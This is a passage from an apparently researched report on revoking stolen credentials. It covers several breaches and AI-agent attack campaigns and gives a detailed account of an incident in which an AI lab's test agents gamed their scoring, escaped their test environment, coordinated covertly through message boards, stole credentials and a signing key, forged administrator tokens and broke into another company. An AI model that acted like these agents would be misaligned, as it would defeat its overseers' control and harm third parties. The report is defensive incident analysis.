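Once Salesloft had confirmed the breach, cutting off access to the Salesforce accounts took a day. All the tokens belonged to one application, so they could be revoked without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. But this covered only Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder also had tokens for Drift Email, the connection to Google mail. Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled the connection. If it did so only on that day, the mail tokens had been usable for 19 days after their first known abuse.

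The intruder had also searched the exported records for more credentials. Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, mentions keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these. Google's investigators therefore advised customers to revoke and replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, so each company needed a complete list of those credentials. If 700 companies each had a 95% chance of finding all their exposed keys, about 35 would have missed at least one.

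Google's team told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Okta leaves out the word "potentially". The figure is a count of organisations that the tokens may have exposed, some of which may have lost nothing.

The security company Cloudflare was among those that lost data, including 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let software use its services). Okta reports that Cloudflare heard of the breach only on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Okta argues that companies need a shared, immediate revocation signal, and it sells products for this. Cloudflare would have learned from a signal on 20 August that Drift's tokens no longer worked, but the greater danger by then was the 104 tokens in the stolen records. Cloudflare needed to know what the intruder had read before it could revoke those. A signal also could not have recovered the data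 stolen in the previous 12 days.

A theft in October 2026 followed the same pattern, but faster. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) describes how an intruder used a credential belonging to ConnectWise, which backs up companies' Microsoft 365 data, to sign in to its customers' accounts. The security firm Huntress had confirmed 162 affected customers by the evening of 16 October, a day after most of the recorded activity. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) later reported more than 2,250 customer accounts, although the version of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) counts these as attempted sign-ins.

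The intruder moved from one customer to the next within a few seconds, which Huntress took as a sign that a script was working through a list. At five seconds per account, a script could sign in to all 700 organisations in the Drift case in about an hour.

ConnectWise's customers couldn't replace the stolen credential because it was stored in ConnectWise's systems. They could only disable the backup application in their own accounts, which Huntress told them to do immediately, and check whether the intruder had added new secrets. Limiting the application's permissions would have been difficult because a backup service needs to read everything it copies and needs write access to restore it. Anyone operating an agent that depends on an outside vendor should therefore record how to disable the vendor's access as well as how to revoke the agent's own keys.

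### Cloudflare, October and November 2023

Cloudflare had faced a similar clean-up two years before the Drift breach. On 18 October 2023 it discovered an attack on its systems and traced it to Okta, which managed its logins. An intruder had stolen an authentication token from Okta and used it to get into Cloudflare's Okta account. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported that month in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company's quick response had contained the attack.

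The intruder had also obtained a set of credentials, and Cloudflare meant to replace all of them. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff missed one service token and three service accounts out of thousands of credentials. Even if there were only 2,000, staff would have replaced 99.8% of them.

Staff left the four credentials alone because they mistakenly believed that nothing used them. Even if they had been right, that would have been a poor reason, because an unused credential is the safest to revoke, as no program will stop working. A company that is unsure whether a leaked key is in use can disable it and see whether anyone complains, which is a small risk compared with leaving it active.

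The token gave access to the servers that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. One of the accounts, set up for the planning software Smartsheet, had administrator rights in the bug database. Another gave access to the company's source code, and the last to a separate cloud environment with no customer data.

The intruder began testing these credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the leak, and got into the wiki and the bug database the next day. It read 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, including some about how Cloudflare had responded to the Okta attack. On 16 November it used the Smartsheet account's rights to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so removing the Smartsheet account would not have shut the intruder out. On 22 November the intruder installed a remote-control program on the server, and over the next day it looked at 120 collections of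 source code and packaged 76 of them for download.

Cloudflare noticed on the following day, which was Thanksgiving.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 15:58 | The intruder adds the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators |
| 16:00 | An automatic alert reaches the security team |
| 16:12 | The team starts to investigate |
| 16:35 | The team disables the Smartsheet account |
| 17:23 | The team finds and disables the account that the intruder created |
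| 21:31 | Cloudflare blocks the intruder's known internet addresses |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | Cloudflare removes the remote-control program |

Disabling the first account within 35 minutes on a public holiday was fast. The intruder had already been active for more than nine days, so an even faster response to the alert would have shortened the intrusion only slightly. An earlier alert would have shortened it much more. One could have been triggered on 16 November, when the Smartsheet account created a new user, because software that synchronises project plans rarely needs to create users.

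Disabling the two accounts also didn't end the intrusion. The last known activity came more than 17 hours after the second account was disabled, and the remote-control program was still on the server. A program that is already running on a company's machine doesn't need the account that installed it. If a hijacked agent can run programs, its operator therefore has to check machines as well as credentials.

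The damage stayed small mainly because the stolen credentials gave access to little. The intruder tried and failed to get into Cloudflare's Okta account, its customer dashboard and a data centre in São Paulo. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys for stopping these attempts. They found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or the network that serves customers. This is the victim's account, but the security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

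Cloudflare couldn't be sure what else the intruder had learned by using the four overlooked credentials, so it replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for traces of the attack. Much of its technical staff worked on this and related repairs from 27 November until 5 January.

### AI agents that search for leaked keys

The intruder at Cloudflare waited almost four weeks before trying the leaked credentials. In a campaign disclosed on 5 November 2026, AI agents both found leaked credentials and tried them. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a free program in which language models carry out penetration tests (attempts to break into a system, normally with its owner's permission). Their agents searched public code on GitHub for application secrets, which applications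 use like passwords to get OAuth tokens without a user present. The agents then signed in as these applications and continued the attack inside the organisations that owned them.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes one of Microsoft's cases, in which an agent was copying data from the victim's key store, a protected service for storing keys and passwords, five minutes after it began its search. When some of its requests failed because they were in the wrong format, the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later, without human help.

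Those five minutes started with the search, when the secret was already public. It could have been public for a day or for several years, since 64% of the keys GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The owner may have had plenty of time to revoke the secret before the agent found it, but had almost none afterwards. At Cloudflare, the security team took 12 minutes just to start investigating its alert. If the victim had been as quick, and an alert had gone off as soon as the agent signed in, the agent would still have had about half an hour in the key store.

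Automatically revoking the application's secret when it first appeared on GitHub would have been more effective than limiting access tokens to five minutes. Short-lived tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because anyone with the secret can get new ones. An application that gets its identity from its platform has no stored secret to publish.

The campaign had more than one victim. In *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, Jones (2026) reports that from 28 October Microsoft saw a single internet address signing in to organisations with application credentials that were still valid. In one case, the attackers took data from key stores and file storage and used the victim's AI services.

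Other intrusions took longer. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, some attacks with ARTEX went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A team that disables an account 35 minutes after an alert could interrupt such an attack if the alert came early enough. The FBI expects ARTEX's heavy traffic to set off alerts, but warns that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. The five-minute and three-hour figures come from fast attacks and don't show how long an average one takes. Operators still have to plan for fast attacks, since attackers can run many attempts at once and need only a few to succeed.

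An engineer therefore has too little time to read the alert, look for the key's owner and ask for permission to revoke the key. An automatic pause would be fast enough. For example, the key store could block any application that suddenly requests every secret, though the rule would have to allow for programs that read many secrets when they start.

Losing control of a key store is especially harmful, because when the victim revokes one key, the intruder can switch to another. The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the typical signs of attacks run by AI, together with fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests. If a stolen application secret gives access to forty other keys, the victim has to treat all forty as stolen, because revoking only the application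 secret would leave the intruder with the other keys. An application should therefore be able to read only the secrets it uses.

Removing the attackers' tool didn't help much either. ARTEX's developer withdrew it from GitHub in October, but copies still circulate, and in early November researchers found over 1,600 installations exposed to the internet. ARTEX relies on outside language models, so its agents can keep reasoning after a victim has revoked every stolen credential. Premise 1, that an intruder acts only through its hosts, is therefore false for these agents.

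### Malware that spreads with stolen credentials

Some malware uses the credentials it steals to spread. Shai-Hulud, for example, spreads through JavaScript packages on npm. When a developer installs an infected package, the malware collects the credentials on the developer's machine. If one of them allows publishing on npm, the malware can release infected versions of the developer's own packages.

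OX Security counted more than 320 affected packages when the malware returned after an earlier outbreak. In May 2026 Microsoft described a related attack, Mini Shai-Hulud, which stole credentials from automated build systems. According to Argon Systems, which republished part of Microsoft's post, the attack reached widely used software through packages that depend on other packages. The number of packages understates the reach of such an attack, because one popular package can have many thousands of users. It is also a poor guide to how many of the stolen credentials anyone later abused.

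Whether such an attack grows depends on how many others each stolen publishing credential yields, on average, before its owner revokes it. If the average is two, one stolen credential leads to 1,024 in the tenth round, whereas at one half the attack soon dies out. Faster revocation lowers the average. But even a developer who revokes a token within the hour protects only the people who would have installed later infected versions. Those who have already installed one need to revoke their own credentials.

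The company that runs the package collection can do more, because it can remove infected packages and revoke everyone's publishing tokens. The Vulners entry for Microsoft's post indicates that GitHub, which owns npm, intervened against Mini Shai-Hulud. Salesloft was in a similar position in the Drift case, where it could end access that hundreds of customers would have taken far longer to end separately.

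AI agents on developers' machines can make this kind of theft easier. According to Microsoft, malware called s1ngularity took over its victims' AI command-line tools and used them to look for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. Such an agent can usually read most of its user's files, so the malware needed little search software of its own. Keeping credentials in a broker outside the agent's reach would have left the malware fewer credentials to find.

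### The cases compared

Published breaches are a biased sample. A company that revokes a stolen key before anything happens has little reason to write about it, so successful revocations are probably more common than these cases suggest. Unnoticed breaches don't get published either, so the typical time to detection may be longer than the nine days at Cloudflare. Detailed timelines come mostly from companies with good logs, and much of the commentary comes from firms that sell protection. The cases are therefore better evidence of how revocation can fail than of how often it fails.

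| Case | Known times | What the first revocation left | Premise 3: the operator can find and end the credentials before serious harm | Premise 4: the intruder cannot replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | 12 days from first known abuse to the end of Salesforce access | Mail tokens, and keys in the exported records | False: the data had already gone | Doubtful: the records contained other working credentials |
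| ConnectWise, 2026 | 162 affected customers confirmed within about two days | Any secrets the intruder had added to customers' accounts | False for customers, who could block the application but not revoke its credential | Doubtful until each customer has checked for new secrets |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | 27 days from leak to first abuse, 9 more to detection, then 35 minutes to the first disabled account | An account the intruder had created, and a remote-control program | False: staff overlooked four credentials, though narrow access limited the harm | False until Cloudflare had removed both |
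| ARTEX case reported by Microsoft, 2026 | 5 minutes from code search to data from the key store | Any credentials copied from the key store | False once the agent had found the secret, but the owner could have revoked it earlier | Doubtful: the key store held possible replacements |
| Shai-Hulud | More than 320 affected packages in one outbreak | Infected copies on other developers' machines | False for a developer acting alone, more plausible for the company that runs npm | False while each victim supplies new publishing credentials |

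## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The agents in this incident were OpenAI's own, and no outsider had hijacked them. OpenAI was testing how well they could break into software. Some of them looked for ways to cheat on test tasks they couldn't solve. They got out of the test environment onto the internet, collected other people's credentials, and used those credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

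The case still bears on Premises 3 and 4. The agents that broke into Hugging Face held working credentials, and its servers accepted these as they would have from a criminal. Both companies tried to find and revoke the agents' credentials (Premise 3), and the agents regained lost access more than once (Premise 4). Most of the account below comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

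### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI meant to keep the tests off the internet. Agents that needed extra software got it from Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Many separate training or test runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

The shared credential let agents in separate runs read and write the same files, so they could leave each other messages without breaking into anything. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board.

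On 26 June an agent used the shared credential to get a refresh token, then used a flaw in Artifactory's renewal procedure to turn it into an administrator's token. Within 22 minutes, agents had created two accounts with administrator rights. Revoking the token at that point would probably have left both accounts working.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to one of the tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July.

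On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' access. By the end of 6 July, it had rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flawed renewal procedure. The tests resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, an agent found another route through it to a public website. That afternoon agents started a new message board, this time writing their messages in folder names. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the board used an entry point that required no login.

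OpenAI had revoked the right credential, but revoking a credential can't end access that doesn't depend on one. On 9 July Artifactory issued tokens valid for a year to agents that hadn't logged in. After that, the agents failed to gain administrator rights until they stole a signing key four days later.

### From public tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test tasks. Hugging Face users had left some of their credentials in public, so the agents did not have to break in for the first step.

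| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 valid user tokens in a public dataset and shares them on the message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens a manipulated dataset and returns its own settings, including production credentials |
| 05:04 | Agents post production credentials on the board |
| 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets |
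| 19:32 | Agents find a private key for Hugging Face's source code |
| 20:18 | They extract a key for its internal network |
| 21:06 | They confirm that a token for its staff messaging system works |
| Around midnight | They use a stolen connector credential to list about 54 destinations in its clusters |
| 12 July, 22:59 | They join the internal network with the stolen key |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code |

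The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company manages as one system.

The 14 user tokens let their holders upload data, which the agents had to do to plant the manipulated dataset. They were bearer tokens, so any agent that read the message board could use them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

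The agents shared credentials, which made them hard to disarm one at a time. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The remaining agents still joined the internal network and downloaded the source code, using credentials that worked even after many of the agents on the board had stopped.

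After the first break-in, the agents mostly read credentials that were stored where they could reach them. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the security vendor Delinea, counts twelve steps from the first upload to the most powerful credentials. In ten of them the agents read something, and in the other two they created tokens with what they had read. One stored object contained 136 keys, including the connector credential and the key for the internal network, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026).

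### Where the limits held

One agent, running on the publicly released model GPT-5.6 Sol, took over a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine that worker ran on. The credentials let the agent read information about the machine and the worker, but Hugging Face's system denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets.

The connector credential, by contrast, worked on several clusters and carried full administrator rights. trackr.live cites a statement by Hugging Face that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. No security team could have responded to the first takeover in time to prevent the second.

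The agents obtained both credentials, which belonged to the same company, during the same weekend. The temporary one did little damage because its permissions were narrow, and its short lifetime made little difference. Those limits also protected only the resources that credential gave access to. Agents that took another path bypassed them by finding a worker whose account was allowed to read the connector's secret.

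### How Hugging Face ended the access

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* puts the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC. That is 46 hours after the first command on a worker and almost 58 hours after the first leak of production credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began to replace others as a precaution. Closing the flaws and rebuilding the machines kept agents on its worker machines from reading the replacement credentials.

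Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out which credentials the agents had touched. It first tried commercial AI models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

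METR found agents that noticed the change. One saw that a token had expired and considered making a new one. Another got an error message, took it for an overloaded service and decided to wait. A third told the message board that its Hugging Face token was now invalid. Revocation should produce reactions like these in an intruder, although by then far fewer agents remained to try something else.

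The stolen keys were still public more than two months after the attack. The agents had stored pieces of their programs in chains of shortened web links, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that outside researchers found keys in these links in September. Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked the keys in July. It hadn't known about these particular links, so revoking the keys protected it from copies it had no way to find and delete.

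### The stolen signing key

OpenAI had a harder problem, because the agents had stolen a signing key, the secret key with which an issuer signs its tokens. Someone who copies it doesn't need to steal tokens any more:

1. The intruder writes a token that names it as an administrator, with any expiry date it likes.
2. It signs the token with the stolen key.
3. The service checks the signature, finds it correct and grants administrator access.

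An intruder that stole the signing key behind the purchasing agent's mailbox token could forge tokens for every mailbox at that provider that relied on the key, including those of companies that had never used an agent. None of these companies could revoke the forged tokens, because the issuer has no record of tokens it didn't issue. Even if the provider found and blocked one, the intruder could make another in less than a second.

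The agents forged access tokens at both companies. On 12 July they used signing material from Hugging Face to forge a token for its storage service, and downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes. On the morning of 13 July they exploited a new flaw in OpenAI's Artifactory, copied its signing key and forged an administrator's token. Half an hour later they were using that token to list Artifactory's users, groups and permissions.

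They also left an encrypted copy of the key, the means to decrypt it and a program for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found this material, decrypted the key and made a new administrator's token, which Artifactory accepted.

These agents hadn't taken part in the theft of the key and didn't need any account or token that the earlier agents had used. Even if OpenAI had deleted every such account and token on 14 July, these agents could still have got in. To shut them out, OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key and make Artifactory reject anything signed with the old one. That would also have invalidated every genuine token signed with the old key, so all the legitimate programs using those tokens would have had to log in again.

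A company can make this less painful by replacing its signing keys on a schedule. If the key had been replaced every day, and services had accepted the old one for one more day, the key stolen on 13 July would have stopped working by the morning of 15 July, even if nobody had noticed the theft. But the flaw that exposed the key remained open until 20 July, and the agents could have used it again to steal the new key.

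The service can also look up each token in the issuer's records, as with the reference tokens described earlier. It then rejects a forged token that has no matching record, even if the token's signature is correct. This defends well against a stolen key, though an intruder with administrator rights may be able to add a matching record.

### The clean-up and the matching credentials

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory at 12:03 on 19 July. At 14:43 agents stole more tokens and used them to read 956 secrets from a protected store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

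In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, disabled 311 package collections that had served as message boards, and shut down six groups of programs that agents had started. They also blocked the flaws that the agents had used and started to rebuild the compromised systems. Removing the accounts alone would have achieved little, because an agent with the signing key could have replaced them in minutes. OpenAI later cut the research workloads off from Artifactory altogether, so agents running there could no longer use forged tokens to access it.

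OpenAI also ran the models on its own computers, so, unlike the victim of an outside attack, it could stop the agents as well as disable their credentials. Premise 1 therefore held in this case. Even so, the company found one more version of the research model still running on 29 July, six days after it had reported that all of them were shut down.

Until 20 July, neither company knew they were dealing with the same agents. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model had driven the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

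During the clean-up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account at a third company, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response to the intrusion. This linked the intruder to OpenAI's agents, since both had held the same credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the account at the third company.

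A record of revoked credentials can thus help to identify an intruder as well as shut it out. If a company also records when and why it revoked each credential, another company can compare its own findings with that record without either side sending working secrets. In this case the comparison came late. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. The agents had used tokens belonging to ordinary Hugging Face users, so the tokens alone gave Hugging Face no reason to contact OpenAI.

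### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI reports that 14 valid tokens were found on 10 July, while METR reports that the agent found two working credentials. The number matters because an intruder with 14 tokens can keep going after losing several. OpenAI's figure seems more likely to be right, since its timeline describes all 14 as valid and METR quotes the agent's note about valid tokens for "multiple accounts".

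OpenAI and METR also differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test tasks. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already judged their tasks impossible and were looking for a way to trick it. On either account, the agents were not trying to destroy anything or steal money, which makes the limited damage less reassuring, because their credentials would have allowed them to do much worse.

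Hugging Face's first disclosure describes an intrusion over a weekend. Hatagale's figure of four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, comes from Hugging Face's later technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI dates the compromise of production systems to 11–13 July. These figures are compatible if the four and a half days include the agents' preparations on a hacked computer elsewhere, which began on 9 July.

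The extent of the access is less clear. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face reported administrator rights on two clusters. OpenAI's summary describes administrator-level access to one cluster and, in another, a program with extensive rights over the machine it ran on. Operators should plan for administrator access to both, because someone who can start such a program can often gain the remaining rights.

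The METR review is the closest thing to an independent check, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have judged the agents too leniently. Their review also ends on 13 July and was not intended to confirm OpenAI's report. The account of the reused signing key and the clean-up therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

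### What faster revocation would have changed

Hugging Face's best opportunity to revoke the 14 user tokens came before the attack. It had issued the tokens itself, and they lay in a public dataset on its own site. It could have scanned for them and revoked them automatically, as some issuers do with keys on GitHub. After the agents found the tokens, about 19 hours passed before the first manipulated dataset appeared. Revoking all 14 in that time would have delayed the attack, but probably not prevented it. Agents had already found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, and there is no evidence that they had run out of tokens to find.

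There was also a gap of 11 hours between agents sharing the first production credentials and running the first command on a worker. Revoking those credentials at once would have ended the private downloads that depended on them, but it wouldn't have prevented the command. The agents ran it by exploiting a flaw in how uploaded datasets were processed, and an ordinary user's token was enough to upload one.

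Once the agents could run commands, defenders could not have kept up by revoking credentials one by one. Between 19:32 and 21:06 on 11 July, the agents found or confirmed three important credentials, roughly one every 47 minutes. A team that took an hour to replace each would have fallen further behind with every credential. The workers could also obtain new temporary credentials from their platform, and a program the agents had installed sent these out whenever a worker started. Disconnecting the workers and closing the flaw would have helped more than replacing any number of credentials.

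OpenAI's most damaging delay came from letting a test continue after an alert on 27 June, even though staff knew which test had triggered it, and had little to do with revocation. OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning more widely, and estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July, and would be fast enough to interrupt an escalation that takes 13 hours. It would still be far too slow to intervene in the one second between the two clusters, where only a narrower connector credential could have helped.

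## How quickly accounts and computing power could be cut off

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours after an alert. That delay had little to do with how fast a service rejects a revoked token. The cut-off time, which runs from the hijack to the moment the last usable credential stops working, has five parts:

cut-off time = detecting + deciding + finding + revoking + waiting

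A person or an automatic check first has to detect the hijack, and someone with the authority to cut the agent off has to decide to do so. The operator then has to find every credential the agent holds and send requests to revoke them. The wait ends when the slowest service stops accepting the old credential. The services process these requests at the same time, so if the storage service takes four seconds and the mail service takes 15 minutes, the company waits 15 minutes. Revoking the slowest credential first can save a little time.

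### Twenty-seven minutes or eleven days

Suppose the purchasing agent's mailbox is at Microsoft, its files and forecasting job are at Amazon, and its language model comes from Google. The example leaves out the card token because separate rules govern payments.

The prepared company has four things that the unprepared company lacks: a monitor that raises an alarm when the agent emails a contract to an unknown address, a person on duty who may cut off the agent without asking anyone, a register of the agent's credentials, and a tested script that revokes them.

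| Step | Prepared company | Unprepared company |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 2 minutes (assumed) | 9 days (observed at Cloudflare) |
| Deciding | 5 minutes (assumed) | 4 hours (assumed) |
| Finding | 1 minute (assumed) | 2 days (assumed) |
| Revoking | 4 minutes (assumed) | 4 hours (assumed) |
| Waiting | 15 minutes (Microsoft's documented upper figure) | 1 hour (default lifetime of a Microsoft token) |
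| Cut-off time | 27 minutes | 11 days and 9 hours |

The nine-day figure comes from a single breach, at a company with a capable security team. The waiting times come from Microsoft's documentation. A company can replace the assumed figures with times from its own drills. If the prepared company's staff took 35 minutes from the alarm to the last revocation, which is how long Cloudflare's team took to disable one account, the cut-off time would be 52 minutes.

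Waiting makes up more than half of the total time in the prepared company and about 0.4% in the unprepared one. Faster revocation signals would therefore help much only if a company already has monitoring and a register.

Revocation reduces the number of minutes that an intruder has, while limits on permissions reduce the harm it can do in each minute:

harm ≈ harm per minute × cut-off time

A hijacked agent that sends one fraudulent email a minute would send 27 from the prepared company and 16,380 from the unprepared one. If the mail service limited the agent to ten messages a day, the totals would be about 10 and 120. The limit helps the unprepared company far more, and it is much easier to set up than round-the-clock monitoring. This calculation doesn't work for harm that happens all at once, such as copying the whole contracts folder.

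GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators can now revoke all tokens of one type during an incident. Previously, GitHub's emergency switch ended all of a user's credentials at once, including those that nobody had reason to distrust. In case a company can't tell whose tokens an intruder has, Google Cloud suggests writing a script in advance that revokes everyone's sessions, and testing it on a few users.

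### Accounts at Microsoft

Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. Continuous access evaluation (CAE) lets Microsoft's services refuse a token before it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) traces CAE to the shared signals described earlier. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the aim is to respond in near real time, but that a response can take up to 15 minutes. The signal goes out when, for example, an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes a user's sessions.

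The 15 minutes apply only if the program using the token supports CAE. Guest accounts don't get this protection. Revoking a user's sessions is much faster than removing her from a group, because a change to a group or an access policy can take up to a day to reach the services.

Programs that support CAE get tokens that last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the signal rather than the expiry date to cut off access. Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, which is true as long as the signal arrives. If the signal were lost between the receiving program and the servers behind it, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a stolen token could work for 28 hours instead of one.

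These rules are for people's accounts, so they also cover a purchasing agent that works through the office manager's account, if its software supports CAE. An agent with its own account gets less protection. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for software accounts works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, and only if the developer has opted in. Access is revoked when the account is disabled, deleted or rated high risk.

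Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks a software account as compromised, which triggers the revocation of its tokens. This works only if the tokens contain the marker that shows support for continuous access evaluation (CAE). Otherwise, the operator has to wait for the tokens to expire, which takes 60 or 90 minutes.

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation doesn't cover managed identities, the accounts that its cloud, Azure, gives to software running on it. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* says that Azure stores these accounts' tokens for about 24 hours and that nobody can force an earlier renewal. So if an agent gets its permissions through a group, removing it from the group may take hours to have an effect. Permissions assigned directly to the identity can be withdrawn faster, within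 10 minutes according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A. An operator can choose between the two arrangements when setting up the agent.

CAE began in January 2022 with mail, file sharing and Teams, and Microsoft has kept extending it, reaching the business-software service Power Platform in August 2026. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) concludes that coverage is "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's account. A company should find out which of its agents' tokens CAE covers by disabling a test account and timing how long its tokens keep working.

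### Accounts at Google and Amazon

Google also treats people and software differently. A person's access token lasts an hour and typically stops working within a few seconds of being revoked, according to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023). Nobody can revoke the access token of a service account, Google's name for an account that belongs to software. Such a token works for up to 60 minutes, or up to 12 hours if the company has extended the limit, according to Google Cloud. Even if someone deletes the key that the agent used to get the token, the token keeps working until it expires.

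The operator can get round this by disabling the service account instead, which cuts off every program that uses it at once. If other programs depend on the account, the operator can add a rule that denies it only the dangerous permissions. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of two minutes for such a rule, and a possible delay of seven minutes or longer. Changes to a group can take hours, and removing a member, which is the change needed in an emergency, is generally slower than adding one.

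Amazon's temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, but an operator can disable them sooner. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that Amazon checks a credential's permissions at every request. If the operator removes all permissions from the agent's role, every credential already issued for that role stops working, whether a person or a program holds it. The change may take a few minutes to reach every server.

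The operator can also have Amazon refuse all of a role's credentials issued before a chosen time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this doesn't affect long-term keys. It also allows new sessions, because legitimate users need them. As with rotation, the operator therefore has to stop the hijacked agent first.

AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns of a delay before deleted long-term keys stop working but gives no figure. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* cites a measurement by Eduard Agavriloae in which deleted Amazon keys could still create new credentials for about four seconds. A script that creates a new key every second could exploit that gap, though it is too short for a person to use. After deleting the purchasing agent's file-storage key, the company should list every key and user created since the hijack, including in the seconds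 after the deletion.

### Machines that keep running

The purchasing agent's cloud role lets it ask Amazon to start machines. Amazon checks the role when it starts a machine, but the machine doesn't need the role to keep running. Revoking the role therefore stops an intruder from starting more machines, but the existing ones keep running.

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign, begun on 2 November 2025, in which attackers used stolen credentials with almost unlimited permissions to mine cryptocurrency at customers' expense. They first looked up how many machines each victim was allowed to run, and sent trial requests that tested their permissions without starting anything. Their mining programs were running within 10 minutes of the first access, so even the prepared company, with its cut-off time of 27 minutes, would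 have been too late to stop them from starting.

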